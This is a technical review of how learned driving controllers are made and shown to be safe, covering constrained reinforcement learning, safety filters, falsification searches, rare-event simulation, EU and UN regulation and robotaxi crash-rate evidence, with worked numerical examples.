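Even a complete proof would cover only the images that the generator can produce. To apply the proof to a real car, the developer would have to show that the generator reproduces everything about real images that affects the braking decision, which testing can support but not prove.

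ISO 26262 recommends formal verification of software units at ASIL C and D, so proofs like these could compensate for some of the methods that fail because nobody can read a network. This is realistic for a small controller that receives position and speed, but the developer of a camera network would first need a usable specification of the images.

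## Simulation experiments on policies trained under safety constraints

Networks that drive from camera images are too large for current tools to verify, so most evidence about their safety comes from experiments. Researchers can train a policy under a safety constraint and then count violations in a simulator. Some training methods limit only the average number of violations, while others are designed to prevent every one.

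### Penalties and the Lagrangian method

The simplest method subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward for each violation. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) note that a small penalty can permit violations, while a large one can make the policy overcautious.

The Lagrangian method replaces the fixed penalty with a weight $\lambda$ that changes during training. The learner maximises the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost. After each batch of simulated runs, the algorithm compares the average cost $\hat{J}_c$ with the limit $b$ and updates the weight:

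$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\hat{J}_c - b)\big).$$

The constant $\eta$ sets how fast the weight reacts. Suppose $b = 25$, $\eta = 0.02$ and $\lambda = 0.9$, and the latest batch has an average cost of 40. The new weight is $0.9 + 0.02 \times 15 = 1.2$.

Suppose the policy can drive fast, for a reward of 100 and a cost of 40, or carefully, for a reward of 70 and a cost of 10. With a weight of 0.9 on the cost, fast driving scores 64 and careful driving 61, so the learner drives fast. With a weight of 1.2, the scores are 52 and 58, so it drives carefully. The cost falls to 10, the weight returns to 0.9, and the cycle repeats. The average cost over all batches equals the limit of 25, but every second policy exceeds the limit by 15.

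Real policies change more gradually, but they can swing in the same way. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports experiments in which a Lagrangian version of PPO, a standard training algorithm, oscillated strongly and often exceeded its limit. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against confusing this method with a hard safety filter, because the policy may violate the constraint while the weight is still adapting.

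### Constrained Policy Optimization

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, limits each update instead. It estimates how a small change $\Delta\theta$ in the network's weights would affect the reward and the cost, then solves

$$\max_{\Delta\theta}\ g^{\top}\Delta\theta \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{J}_c + q^{\top}\Delta\theta \le b, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} H\,\Delta\theta \le \delta.$$

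Here $g$ and $q$ are the estimated slopes of the reward and the cost. The last condition keeps the new policy close to the old one, where $H$ measures how much the policy's behaviour changes.

If a policy has one adjustable weight, with $g = 3$, $q = 2$, $H = 1$ and $\delta = 0.5$, the weight can change by at most 1. When the average cost is 24 and the limit is 25, a change of 1 would increase the reward most but raise the cost to 26, so CPO limits the change to 0.5. When the cost is 40, no permitted change brings it below 38, so CPO uses the update only to reduce the cost.

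The slopes are local estimates from a sample of runs, so a step that looks acceptable can still exceed the limit. In the *SteinGate* (2026) experiments, CPO's cost stayed close to or above the limit during training, and the cost of the Lagrangian methods stayed above it.

### The benchmarks

OpenAI released Safety Gym, the first widely used benchmark for these methods, in 2019. Ji and colleagues published its successor, Safety-Gymnasium, in 2023. In both, a simulated robot has a task, a reward and a separate cost. In the Goal task, the robot must reach a target without hitting obstacles. In the Circle task, it gets reward for driving fast around a circle but must stay inside a wall. In the velocity tasks, as *CAPSULE* (2026) describes them, the robot gets more reward for moving faster but incurs a cost whenever it exceeds a speed threshold.

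CPO and the Lagrangian methods now serve mainly as baselines for newer ones. *CSPO* (2026) tests 11 earlier methods on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks. *CRAX* (2026) introduces a faster benchmark, in which each method trains ten times, for 500 million steps each time, with a different random seed.

The newer methods generally keep closer to the limit, at least in comparisons run by their developers. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) reports violation rates below 0.5 per cent on two Goal tasks, with rewards close to the best baseline's. On a third task, with a simulated racing car, the method had fewer violations than two recent competing methods but earned less reward.

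None of these robots drives in traffic. The benchmark's "Car" has two driven wheels and a free-rolling third, and it moves among pillars and walls. Other experiments do cover driving. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) surveys 47 works on methods with hard safety guarantees, 18 of them on autonomous driving. Only two of those 18 included physical experiments, one with a small-scale racing car.

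### What a cost limit permits

The usual limit in these benchmarks is an average cost of 25 per run, and *CRAX* counts a policy as safe if its cost is below that. If each step in violation adds 1 to the cost, a policy can break the constraint for 24 steps in every run and still count as safe. A method whose cost closely follows the limit therefore has about as many violations as the limit allows. As with policies A and B earlier, the average doesn't show whether the violations are spread over many runs or concentrated in a few.

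Nguyen and colleagues (2025) object in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that such limits permit rare catastrophic failures. They also think the limits conflict with the idea of an operational design domain, which specifies conditions in which a certain class of failure should never occur.

Setting the limit to zero would solve this in theory. Costs cannot be negative, so an expected cost of zero means violations have zero probability. In practice, the algorithm estimates the expected cost from a sample of runs. If a policy crashes once in 10,000 runs, a batch of 100 will contain no crash about 99 per cent of the time, and the algorithm will not correct the policy for crashing.

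The limit also applies to the policy that training is meant to produce, and the learner may break it many times during training. Those violations matter little in a simulator, but they rule out training on a road.

### Learning the worst moment instead of a sum

A cost limit applies to an average over all starting states. Reachability-based methods instead learn whether the constraint can still hold from each particular state. They use the recursion from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, but the value also depends on the first action, so the learner can compare actions without knowing the equations of motion:

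$$Q(s,a) = \min\Big(l(s),\ \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big).$$

As before, $l$ is the margin and $s'$ is the next state. A negative $Q$ means a violation will follow even if every later action is the best one available.

To make learning stable, researchers usually add a discount factor $\gamma$ and train the network towards

$$(1-\gamma)\,l(s) + \gamma \min\Big(l(s),\ \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big).$$

This biases the learned value towards optimism. Suppose the braking car is 3 m from the obstacle at about 5.5 m/s and needs 3.02 m to stop, so the true value is −0.02 m. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the training target is $0.01 \times 3 + 0.99 \times (-0.02)$, or about +0.01 m, so a state from which the car cannot stop in time looks safe. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat the learned value as a practical estimate rather than a certificate and allow for an extra margin.

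Zhang and colleagues tested several uses of this value on a system much like the braking car. The system's position had to stay within 1 unit of the centre, but the reward was highest 2 units away. One baseline, reachability constrained reinforcement learning, enforces the learned value with a Lagrangian weight. Its results varied greatly between seeds, which they attribute to the unstable interaction between the policy and the weight. Their method, FAITH, uses the learned value in a safety filter. It kept the system safe from every starting state where safety was possible, and its total reward was within 1 per cent of the calculated optimum.

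In 350 of the 4,096 test runs, the system started too fast to avoid a violation. FAITH braked immediately and kept the overshoot as small as any method did. Ordinary PPO with a large fixed penalty did equally well, so FAITH showed no advantage over simple penalties in these runs.

### Safety at every training step

Some methods prevent violations during training by checking each action before it takes effect. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish three such methods. Action replacement swaps an unsafe action for a safe one, which may be random or come from a backup controller. Action projection picks the safe action closest to the one the policy proposed, as a barrier filter does. Action masking lets the policy choose only from safe actions.

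With replacement and projection, the developer must also decide what the learner records. Suppose the braking network proposes to coast and the safety layer brakes instead. The learner can record "coast" with the result of braking, or it can record "brake". It can also record "coast" with a penalty, which teaches the network to avoid proposals that need correction.

Krasowski and colleagues compared these options on an inverted pendulum and a simulated quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, using five training algorithms with ten seeds each. The unconstrained baselines still violated the constraint after training converged. The methods with a safety layer never violated it, as expected from the theory, because the simulated disturbances always stayed within the bound the safety layer was designed for.

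On the quadrotor, action replacement earned the highest average reward of the three methods and intervened less often than projection. Projection tends to place the system at the edge of the safe set, which leaves few safe actions at the next step, and small numerical errors can then leave the optimisation without a solution. Adding a penalty for corrected actions improved both replacement and projection. These rankings come from systems with at most six state variables, and other tasks may produce a different order. For example, in one adaptive cruise control study in the paper's survey, agents learned slightly faster with masking than with projection.

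All three methods require a model with reliable error bounds. In *A computationally lightweight safe learning algorithm*, Baumann, Kowalczyk and colleagues (2023) instead start from a controller known to be safe and change its settings carefully. Their algorithm requires a limit on how fast the margin can change as a setting changes.

In the braking example, the setting could be the distance at which the car starts to brake. If a trial at 6 m leaves a clearance of at least 2.2 m, and the clearance falls by no more than 1 m for each metre the car delays braking, the algorithm may try any distance down to 3.8 m. If the clearance could fall by as much as 2 m per metre, the algorithm may go down only to 4.9 m. Baumann and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every trial is safe. They tested the algorithm on a simulated robot arm with two tuning parameters, far fewer than a neural network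 has.

A learner with neither a model nor a known rate of change may have to cross the constraint boundary to find it. Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021), in *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints*, gave a toy vehicle with one state variable a cautious first guess at its constraint. It learned a nearly optimal safe policy in 20 short episodes, failing four times. The method was efficient because the constraint had to be accurate only near the actions that the policy would select. The failures were harmless in simulation, but with a real car they would be collisions.

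### Training with the filter in the loop

Because limiting average cost still allows some violations, one could instead train the policy only for high reward and rely on a run-time filter to catch violations. This approach works only as well as the filter does, and it can reduce performance if the policy never encountered the filter in training.

Krasowski and colleagues saw a need for more theory on whether safety layers keep a policy from becoming optimal. Oh and colleagues have since proved that a policy trained and used with a perfect filter can achieve as much reward as the best policy that never violates the constraint. A perfect filter changes an action only if the action would take the system out of the largest safe set.

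A policy that is always safe never triggers the filter, so it earns the same reward with the filter as without it. Any other policy becomes safe once the filter corrects its actions, so it cannot earn more than the best safe policy.

An overcautious filter can cost the car time that further training cannot recover. For example, a filter that assumes weaker brakes than the car has makes it slow down earlier than necessary.

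Oh and colleagues tested two imperfect filters on the Goal and Circle tasks with five seeds. One filter simulated each proposed action followed by a fallback policy to check that the robot could reach a safe stop. It allowed no violations during training in either task. The other used a learned value function and allowed some violations, but fewer than CPO or an unconstrained algorithm whose runs ended at the first violation. The policies trained with filters earned at least as much reward as both baselines.

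The first filter could presumably predict the robot's motion with the same simulator that then moved it, which a filter on a real car could not do. The violation counts also exclude any violations that occurred while the researchers trained the filters' components by trial and error.

In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) examined how much it helps to train a controller with a predictive safety filter. A simulated drone had to follow a figure-eight that extended slightly beyond its permitted area. They trained each version of the controller with five random seeds and tested it with and without the filter. The highest possible total reward was 250.

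| Training | Reward with filter | Reward without filter | Training steps in violation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
| No filter, best penalty for violations | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% |
| Filter, moderate penalty for corrections | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% |
| Filter, larger penalty for corrections | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% |

With the filter on, none of the policies violated the constraints in the final tests, even those trained without it. Training with the filter raised the reward by only 2 per cent over the best alternative, which is small compared with the spread between test runs. The much larger benefit was that violations almost disappeared during training. The remaining 0.22 per cent occurred because the researchers had softened the filter's constraints so that its optimisation always had a solution.

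Tests on a real drone gave a similar result. Training with the filter produced 20 per cent more reward than training without any safety measure, but less than 2 per cent more than training that penalised violations.

The effect was larger in some of Zhang and colleagues' tests. On a Circle task with the Car robot, FAITH earned a reward of 19.2 and was safe in every test run. When they removed the filter's effect from the policy's training but kept the filter afterwards, the reward fell to 9.0 and the share of safe runs to 98.4 per cent. Driving fast around the circle pushes the robot towards the wall, so a policy trained without the filter's effect probably triggers the filter often.

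Zhang and colleagues also trained a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints to walk without entering protected areas. Without a filter, 80.4 per cent of runs were safe. With the FAITH filter, 99.95 per cent were safe, and the robot kept 97 per cent of the original reward. This is a large improvement for a system far too complex for grid-based methods. But two of the 4,096 runs were still unsafe, although the robot could have stayed safe in every run by standing still. The filter was a trained network, so it had no formal guarantee. The tests on a physical humanoid were demonstrations without safety statistics.

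A policy can also become dependent on the filter. In the drone experiment, removing the filter cut one policy's reward from 214.1 to 31.2, and every policy violated the constraints without it. Penalising the filter's corrections more heavily preserved the reward but did not make the policy safe on its own. A developer could therefore not count such a policy as a redundant element in an ASIL decomposition, so the filter would have to meet the full requirement.

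## Searching for failures and estimating how rare they are

A policy that crashes once in 10,000 runs will pass a 1,000-run test about nine times out of ten. Engineers can search for the scenarios in which it crashes, or estimate how often it would crash in normal use. The trajectory score helps with both. However, a search yields only examples of failure, and a safety case may also need a failure rate.

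### Searching with the trajectory score

Falsification is a search for a simulated scenario that violates the specification. A scenario consists of a starting state $s_0$ and everything that acts on the system from outside, such as the braking of a car ahead. In the usual formulation, which *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) sets out, the search minimises the robustness value $\rho$ of the resulting trajectory:

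$$\min_{s_0,\ d(\cdot)}\ \rho\big(\varphi,\ \text{trajectory from } s_0 \text{ under } d\big).$$

*Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems* (2024) describes falsification as a loop in which a program picks a scenario, simulates it, computes the score and uses the score to choose the next scenario. The program stops when the score is negative or when it reaches its limit on time or simulations. It doesn't use the controller's internals, so falsification works for networks that are too large to verify.

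Suppose a learned controller coasts until the obstacle is 6 m away and then brakes at 4 m/s², whatever the speed. The car starts 8 m from the obstacle, and the search can vary its speed $v$. The smallest margin is then $6 - v^2/8$, though the search program doesn't know this formula. A search by simulated annealing, a common optimisation method, might go as follows:

| Run | Speed tried | Smallest margin | Next move |
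| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5.0 m/s | 2.9 m | start from here |
| 2 | 6.0 m/s | 1.5 m | lower score, so continue from 6.0 m/s |
| 3 | 5.5 m/s | 2.2 m | higher score, so stay at 6.0 m/s |
| 4 | 6.6 m/s | 0.6 m | lower score, so continue from 6.6 m/s |
| 5 | 7.1 m/s | −0.3 m | violation found, so stop |

In run 3, the algorithm could also have moved to the worse speed. It occasionally makes such moves, though less often as the search goes on, because otherwise it could get stuck at a point where every small change raises the score. A score that recorded only "crash" or "no crash" would have been the same in the first four runs and given the search no direction.

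The search also needs limits. If it includes speeds of 9 m/s, it will find a crash that no controller could have prevented. Chou and colleagues object to "do not crash" as a specification for this reason, since no controller can avoid hitting a slow car that cuts in closely enough. They propose starting searches on the boundary of the safe set, where avoiding a violation is hard but possible. For the car 8 m away, that means a speed of about 8.9 m/s. To choose the other car's behaviour, they solve the safety game from the opponent's side and look for disturbances that force a violation.

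In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) tested Apollo 3.5, an open-source driving system that detects obstacles with neural networks. In their scenario, the car turns right while a pedestrian hesitates partway across the road. They varied when the pedestrian sets off, how far the pedestrian walks before hesitating, and how long the pedestrian hesitates. The specification required the centres of the car and the pedestrian to stay more than 2.5 m apart.

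The tool drew the three values at random for each of 1,294 simulated tests, though it can also use an optimiser. About 26 tests (2 per cent) violated the specification. Most of these failures were in one cluster, and others occurred at long starting delays. Fremont and colleagues argue that a few hand-picked tests could not have revealed this pattern.

Other methods concentrate on near misses. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2025) describes a method that predicts where a simulated car could be a moment later, flags situations that nearly went wrong, and tries small variations of each. It exposed 129 per cent more failures than random testing and 38 per cent more than an existing failure predictor. These percentages compare search methods and do not measure how safe the tested driving systems were.

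Industry has been slower to adopt such searches. Practitioners who took part in *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of testing research, found one evolutionary search tool promising. But many of their scenarios are recordings of real drives, which they cannot fully modify, and their infrastructure does not yet support large-scale arbitrary simulation.

### When the search finds nothing

If a search finds no failure, the system may be safe or the search may have missed one. For its experiments, *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) selected formulas for which simulated annealing found a violation in 55 to 90 per cent of searches. The other 10 to 45 per cent missed a violation that existed.

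Repeating the search makes it less likely that a failure is missed. If each independent search misses it with probability 0.45, five searches all miss it with a probability of about 2 per cent. However, this calculation needs the miss rate, which nobody knows for a failure that nobody has found. Many failures can remain even when testing finds none, as with the retrained highway network from the verification study, which completed 1,000 test runs without a crash but still had thousands of crash situations.

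The search may also miss a failure because it never tries the inputs that cause it. To keep the problem manageable, programs often choose values for an input, such as the lead car's braking, at a few evenly spaced times and draw straight lines between them. If the braking is set only once a second, the search will never try a quick tap on the brakes. Proving that the score is positive for every trajectory would rule out failures, but as *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) points out, no algorithm can do this for systems in general.

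Random tests find failures less efficiently, but they can be used to bound the probability of failure. If 1,294 tests drawn at random from a fixed distribution had produced no violation, the violation probability under that distribution would be below 0.23 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The same number of tests chosen by an optimiser would not support this bound, because the optimiser does not sample scenarios in proportion to how often they occur.

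### Counting hours and miles without a failure

Engineers can apply the same reasoning to driving time. Suppose failures occur independently at a constant rate $\lambda$ per hour. The probability of seeing none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below $\lambda$, a test without failures must be long enough that a system with rate $\lambda$ would pass it at most 5 per cent of the time:

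$$e^{-\lambda T} \le 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad T \ge \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}.$$

For a rate of $10^{-8}$ per hour, $T$ is about $3 \times 10^8$ hours. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving day and night would need 34 years. One failure during the test would raise the required time to about $4.7 \times 10^8$ hours.

The rate of $10^{-8}$ comes from the ASIL D target for random hardware failures. It is a convenient benchmark, but ISO 26262 doesn't set it as a target for a learned controller.

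The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND study by Kalra and Paddock (2016). To show with 95 per cent confidence that automated cars do no worse than the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving nonstop at an average of 25 mph. Estimating the rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, because the test would have to include nearly 100 deaths.

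*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 6.62 billion kilometres (4.1 billion miles) for validating automated motorway driving. The estimates differ because they concern different roads and claims, but all are too large to cover in road tests before release. They also hold only if the software stays the same throughout, so a developer who retrains the network after 100 million miles must justify still counting those miles.

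### Acceptance figures in regulation

The European Union's Regulation 2022/1426 sets the conditions for approving fully automated vehicles. The manufacturer defines its own acceptance criteria and must show that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services. A footnote gives $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative figure, based on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars in the EU. Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, stress that this figure is only an example. A manufacturer may instead count deaths per kilometre or per trip, or use another method, if it can justify the choice.

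Demonstrating a rate of $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour would take 30 million hours without a death, a tenth of the time needed for $10^{-8}$. The $10^{-8}$ figure, however, covers hardware failures that violate a safety goal, and these need not kill anyone. At 25 mph, Kalra and Paddock's human death rate is about $2.7 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour, so the European figure of $10^{-7}$ is less than half the average American rate at that speed.

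The EU regulation, published on EUR-Lex, also contains a few limits that an engineer could write directly as trajectory constraints. A vehicle with standing or unbelted passengers must normally keep its combined horizontal acceleration at or below 2.4 m/s². A vehicle that stops itself because it can no longer drive safely should aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s², except after a severe failure.

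The United Nations' vehicle forum adopted the first global rules for driverless systems on 24 June 2026. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must present a safety case and show that there is no unreasonable risk. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* gives the January draft's benchmark as a "competent and careful human driver". A session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that follows vehicle rules, records that the March drafts relied more on the safety case and on monitoring after release than on strict pass/fail tests. Manufacturers may use simulation, but UN News (2026) reports that their simulation tools must meet strict credibility criteria.

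### Making rare failures common in simulation

Simulated hours are cheaper than real ones, but at $10^{-8}$ failures per hour, nearly all of them are uneventful. Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions more common in the simulation and then corrects for having done so. If a scenario has probability $p$ on the road and $q$ in the simulation, each run of it gets the weight $p/q$:

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\ \mathbb{1}[\text{run } i \text{ fails}].$$

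Suppose one road in 1,000 is icy, and the policy crashes on 10 per cent of icy roads and never on dry ones. The true crash probability is 0.0001, so 1,000 ordinary simulations will probably contain no crash. If the engineer uses importance sampling and makes half of the simulated roads icy, 1,000 runs will produce about 50 crashes. Each crash has a weight of $0.001/0.5 = 0.002$, so the estimate is $50 \times 0.002/1{,}000 = 0.0001$, which matches the true probability. The typical error is about 14 per cent. Ordinary simulation would need roughly 530,000 runs for the same precision.

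The method works this well only because the engineer knew that ice was the problem. Suppose low sun also causes a crash on one dry road in 10,000, which doubles the true probability to 0.0002. The simulation includes only 500 dry roads, so it has a 95 per cent chance of missing this failure and leaving the estimate near 0.0001. If one such crash does occur in the simulation, its weight of about 2 raises the estimate to about 0.002, ten times the true value.

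Researchers have therefore trained programs to find where to concentrate the simulation. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained the surrounding cars to drive normally most of the time and make a dangerous manoeuvre at a critical moment. They reported that this made the evaluation $10^3$ to $10^5$ times faster, which at face value would reduce $3 \times 10^8$ hours to between 3,000 and 300,000. They measured this speedup only on the systems and traffic models they tested, and another driving system could fail in situations that the trained cars seldom create.

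### Splitting a rare event into likelier steps

Adaptive multilevel splitting does not need a guess about the cause of failure. It uses the trajectory score to approach a violation in stages. With falling thresholds $\infty = \gamma_0 > \gamma_1 > \dots > \gamma_M = 0$, *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) writes the failure probability as a product, which in the notation used here is

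$$P(\rho < 0) = \prod_{m=1}^{M} P(\rho < \gamma_m \mid \rho < \gamma_{m-1}).$$

Each factor is much larger than the product, so a modest number of simulations can estimate it.

A program might simulate 100 drives that differ only in random sensor noise and find that the car comes within 3 m of the obstacle in 50 of them. It discards the other 50. To replace each one, it copies one of the remaining drives up to the moment the car first came within 3 m, then simulates the rest with fresh noise. All 100 drives now come within 3 m, and the program repeats the procedure with a smaller distance.

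If 20 of the 100 drives end in a crash after six such stages, the estimated probability is $0.5^6 \times 0.2$, or about 0.003. The program has simulated 100 complete drives and 300 partial ones, while 400 ordinary simulations would produce about one crash on average. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) adds that the method can find several unrelated kinds of failure, because it does not rely on a model of where the failures are.

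Innes and Ramamoorthy (2024), in *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations*, tested splitting on a simulated motorway lane change. The car had a conventional optimising controller and made random detection errors modelled on those of a neural lidar detector. They started with 250 drives and discarded the 25 safest at each stage. The table shows the estimated probability of breaking each of four traffic rules, over five repetitions, next to a reference value from 100,000 ordinary simulations.

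| Rule | Reference | 250 ordinary simulations | Learned importance sampling | Splitting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep a safe distance | 0.91% | 1.2% | 0.0007% | 0.88% |
| Do not brake unnecessarily | 0.20% | 0 | almost 0 | 0.15% |
| Do not obstruct traffic | 0.36% | 0 | almost 0 | 0.47% |
| Do not drive faster than traffic on the left | 0.0048% | 0 | 0 | 0.035% |

Splitting gave good estimates for the first three rules. For the rule broken least often, its estimate was seven times too high, and the reported spread between repetitions was larger than the estimate. The reference value for that rule is also rough, since it corresponds to only about five violations. With 10 per cent of the drives discarded at each stage, reaching this probability takes about 94 stages and about 2,600 simulations, most of them partial. Ordinary simulation would need about 21,000 runs to expect one violation.

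The importance sampler's failure was harder to notice. For the third rule, it learned to produce more and more violations, while its estimate of their probability fell to a few parts in $10^{18}$. Innes and Ramamoorthy think it had concentrated on a small set of very unlikely failures. A developer without the reference value might have taken the low estimate as evidence that the car was extremely safe.

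Splitting can also fail when every drive in a stage has the same score, because the program then has no basis for choosing which ones to keep. This happened too often with the rule that was broken least often when the researchers discarded too many or too few drives at a time. The estimate converges to the right answer as the number of drives grows, but the method gives no bound on the error for a fixed number.

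### When the simulator or the scenarios are wrong

These methods all estimate the failure rate in simulation, and running them longer does not bring that rate closer to the one on the road. Ploeg and colleagues describe an approval procedure for Singapore that uses driving data to estimate how often traffic situations occur, then samples more heavily from the dangerous extremes, for which there is usually the least recorded data.

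Small errors there can have large effects. In the earlier example, full braking left 4.4 m to spare, and with a standard deviation of 1 m in the stopping distance the car failed about 5 times in a million. If the standard deviation is really 1.2 m, or 20 per cent higher, the car fails about 120 times in a million, which is more than twenty times as often.

Fremont and colleagues measured how far their simulator was from reality. They repeated seven of their simulated tests on a track, with a real car and a pedestrian dummy, for 23 runs in all. Setting up took about eight people half a day. In four of the tests, the smallest distances between the centres of the car and the pedestrian were:

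| Result in simulation | Simulated distance | Distances on the track |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Violation | 2.23 m | 2.06 m (collision), 2.24 m, 4.02 m, 6.19 m |
| Violation | 1.91 m | 1.58 m, 2.24 m, 2.44 m, 3.24 m |
| No violation | 4.78 m | 3.40 m, 8.01 m, 8.05 m, 8.48 m, 14.38 m |
| No violation | 5.85 m | 1.94 m, 5.73 m, 6.36 m |

The simulator was useful for choosing track tests. Of the eight runs it predicted would violate the specification, five did, and 14 of the 15 runs it predicted would be safe were safe. It was much less useful for reproducing exact trajectories. Even when the researchers fed the timings from the track back into the simulator, the simulated and real trajectories differed by 5 to 11 metres or seconds at their worst point. The researchers concluded that the simulator was not accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

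The table also shows that the score can rank a near miss as worse than a collision. The car hit the dummy in a run with a smallest distance of 2.06 m, but two runs with smaller distances, 1.58 m and 1.94 m, ended without contact. The score uses the distance between centres, and a car is longer than it is wide, so a dummy beside the door can be closer to the car's centre than one hit by the front bumper.

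Failures that the simulator misses are the most damaging errors in a rare-event estimate. Suppose 1 simulated run in 10,000 fails, and 1 in 1,000 of the apparently safe runs would have failed on a real road. The true failure rate is then about eleven times the estimate. To detect such an error, the developer would need thousands of matching real runs, and each one took 10 to 15 minutes on the track.

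### Failure records without enough detail

Data from real driving avoid the simulator's errors, but the records must contain enough detail. Salako and Muhammad study a monitor that lets a driving network's plan through or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by missing a hazard, and a coarse record shows that it failed but not how. In their example, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions, including two false alarms and two missed hazards.

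With the full record, a standard calculation puts the rate of missed hazards below 0.013 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. If only the total of four failures is known, anywhere from zero to four of them could be missed hazards, and the bound could be anywhere from 0.006 to 0.018 per cent. Salako and Muhammad find that an assessor who uses coarse data conservatively can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

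Detailed records bring back some of the dependence on simulation. If the monitor brakes and no crash follows, the safe outcome doesn't show that braking was necessary. Analysts have to use the recorded data to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, including how other drivers might have reacted. In their calculations, Salako and Muhammad assume that the resulting labels are correct and that successive decisions are independent, although a monitor that misses a hazard at one moment may well miss it again a tenth of a second later.

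### Crash rates of driverless fleets

Driverless taxis have now covered enough distance for researchers to compare their crash rates with those of human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study by researchers at the robotaxi company Waymo, examined the company's driverless cars. Crashes with suspected serious or worse injuries were 85 per cent less frequent than the human benchmark, and crashes that injured pedestrians were 92 per cent less frequent.

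This is direct evidence about harm, which ISO 26262 uses to define risk, and it doesn't depend on a simulator. It applies to the cities and conditions where the cars drove. The distance is still too short to judge the rate of deaths. It is about a fifth of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated a fleet would have to drive without a death.

Crash rates are much weaker evidence of whether a fleet satisfies a particular trajectory constraint. A fleet could break a rule on following distance every day without crashing, because the car ahead seldom brakes hard. It could also follow every rule and still be hit from behind. The crash rate reflects the whole service, including its sensors, safety mechanisms, maps and choice of roads, so it does not show how often the learned controller proposed an unsafe action and another component prevented the harm.

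A developer with access to the cars' logs could count violations of a constraint directly. Any errors in the cars' own measurements would carry over into the count, as the earlier case of the robotaxi and the articulated bus illustrates.

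## Case reports: safety arguments, production designs and a crash investigation

The crash record of a driverless fleet reflects the whole vehicle, so it doesn't show how much a safety filter contributed. The developer has to establish this in the safety case, because the filter's contribution determines how rigorously both the filter and the learned controller must be built.

### What credit a filter earns

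Hess and colleagues found that earlier surveys of safety filters had not examined how filters fit into functional safety standards. They describe risk as a product of four factors, which has to stay below an acceptance criterion $A_H$:

$$R_{HB} \cdot P_{E|HB} \cdot P_{C|E} \cdot P_{S|C} \le A_H.$$

$R_{HB}$ is the rate of hazardous behaviour, and $P_{E|HB}$ is the probability that this behaviour leads to a critical event. $P_{C|E}$ is the probability that the critical event cannot be controlled, and $P_{S|C}$ is the probability that an uncontrolled event causes severe harm.

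Suppose the braking network fails to respond to an obstacle once in 100 hours, and one time in ten the obstacle is close enough to matter. Half of those events are uncontrollable, and a tenth of the uncontrollable ones kill someone. That gives $0.01 \times 0.1 \times 0.5 \times 0.1 = 5 \times 10^{-5}$ deaths per hour. To reach the EU's indicative figure of $10^{-7}$, a filter would have to cut the uncontrollable share from one half to one in 1,000.

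Hess and colleagues argue that in the ideal case a filter reduces $P_{C|E}$ to zero, because a safe action exists in every state of a safe set. This assumes that the developer knows all the relevant limits and disturbances, that the sensors are accurate, and that the safe set has a valid proof. If the radar fails to detect the obstacle in one critical event out of 100, $P_{C|E}$ is at least 0.01 even if the proof is valid. The risk in the example is then $10^{-6}$ per hour, ten times the target.

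They acknowledge that real filters can only lower the probability, because disturbances may be partly unknown and a pedestrian may be hidden from the sensors. Certifying the safe set can also take about as much effort as validating the controller, which would remove much of the reason for having a filter. They expect filters to reduce testing, but nobody has yet shown that one proof can replace tests of a whole class of similar scenarios.

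Another problem is that they treat $P_{C|E}$ as controllability, the standard's rating of what people can do. A filter doesn't change that rating, and ISO 26262 requires engineers to rate hazards as if the item had no internal safety mechanisms. The pedestrian hazard for a driverless car is therefore rated S3, E4 and C3, which gives ASIL D, with or without a filter. The filter is credited later, as a mechanism that meets the safety goal, and both its software and its hardware inherit the goal's ASIL.

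The four-factor product is still useful for estimating the remaining risk, which is closer to what ISO 21448 requires. Hess and colleagues also point out that ISO/PAS 8800 calls for logic that supervises and limits AI components, possibly with a non-AI backup. A filter fits that description well.

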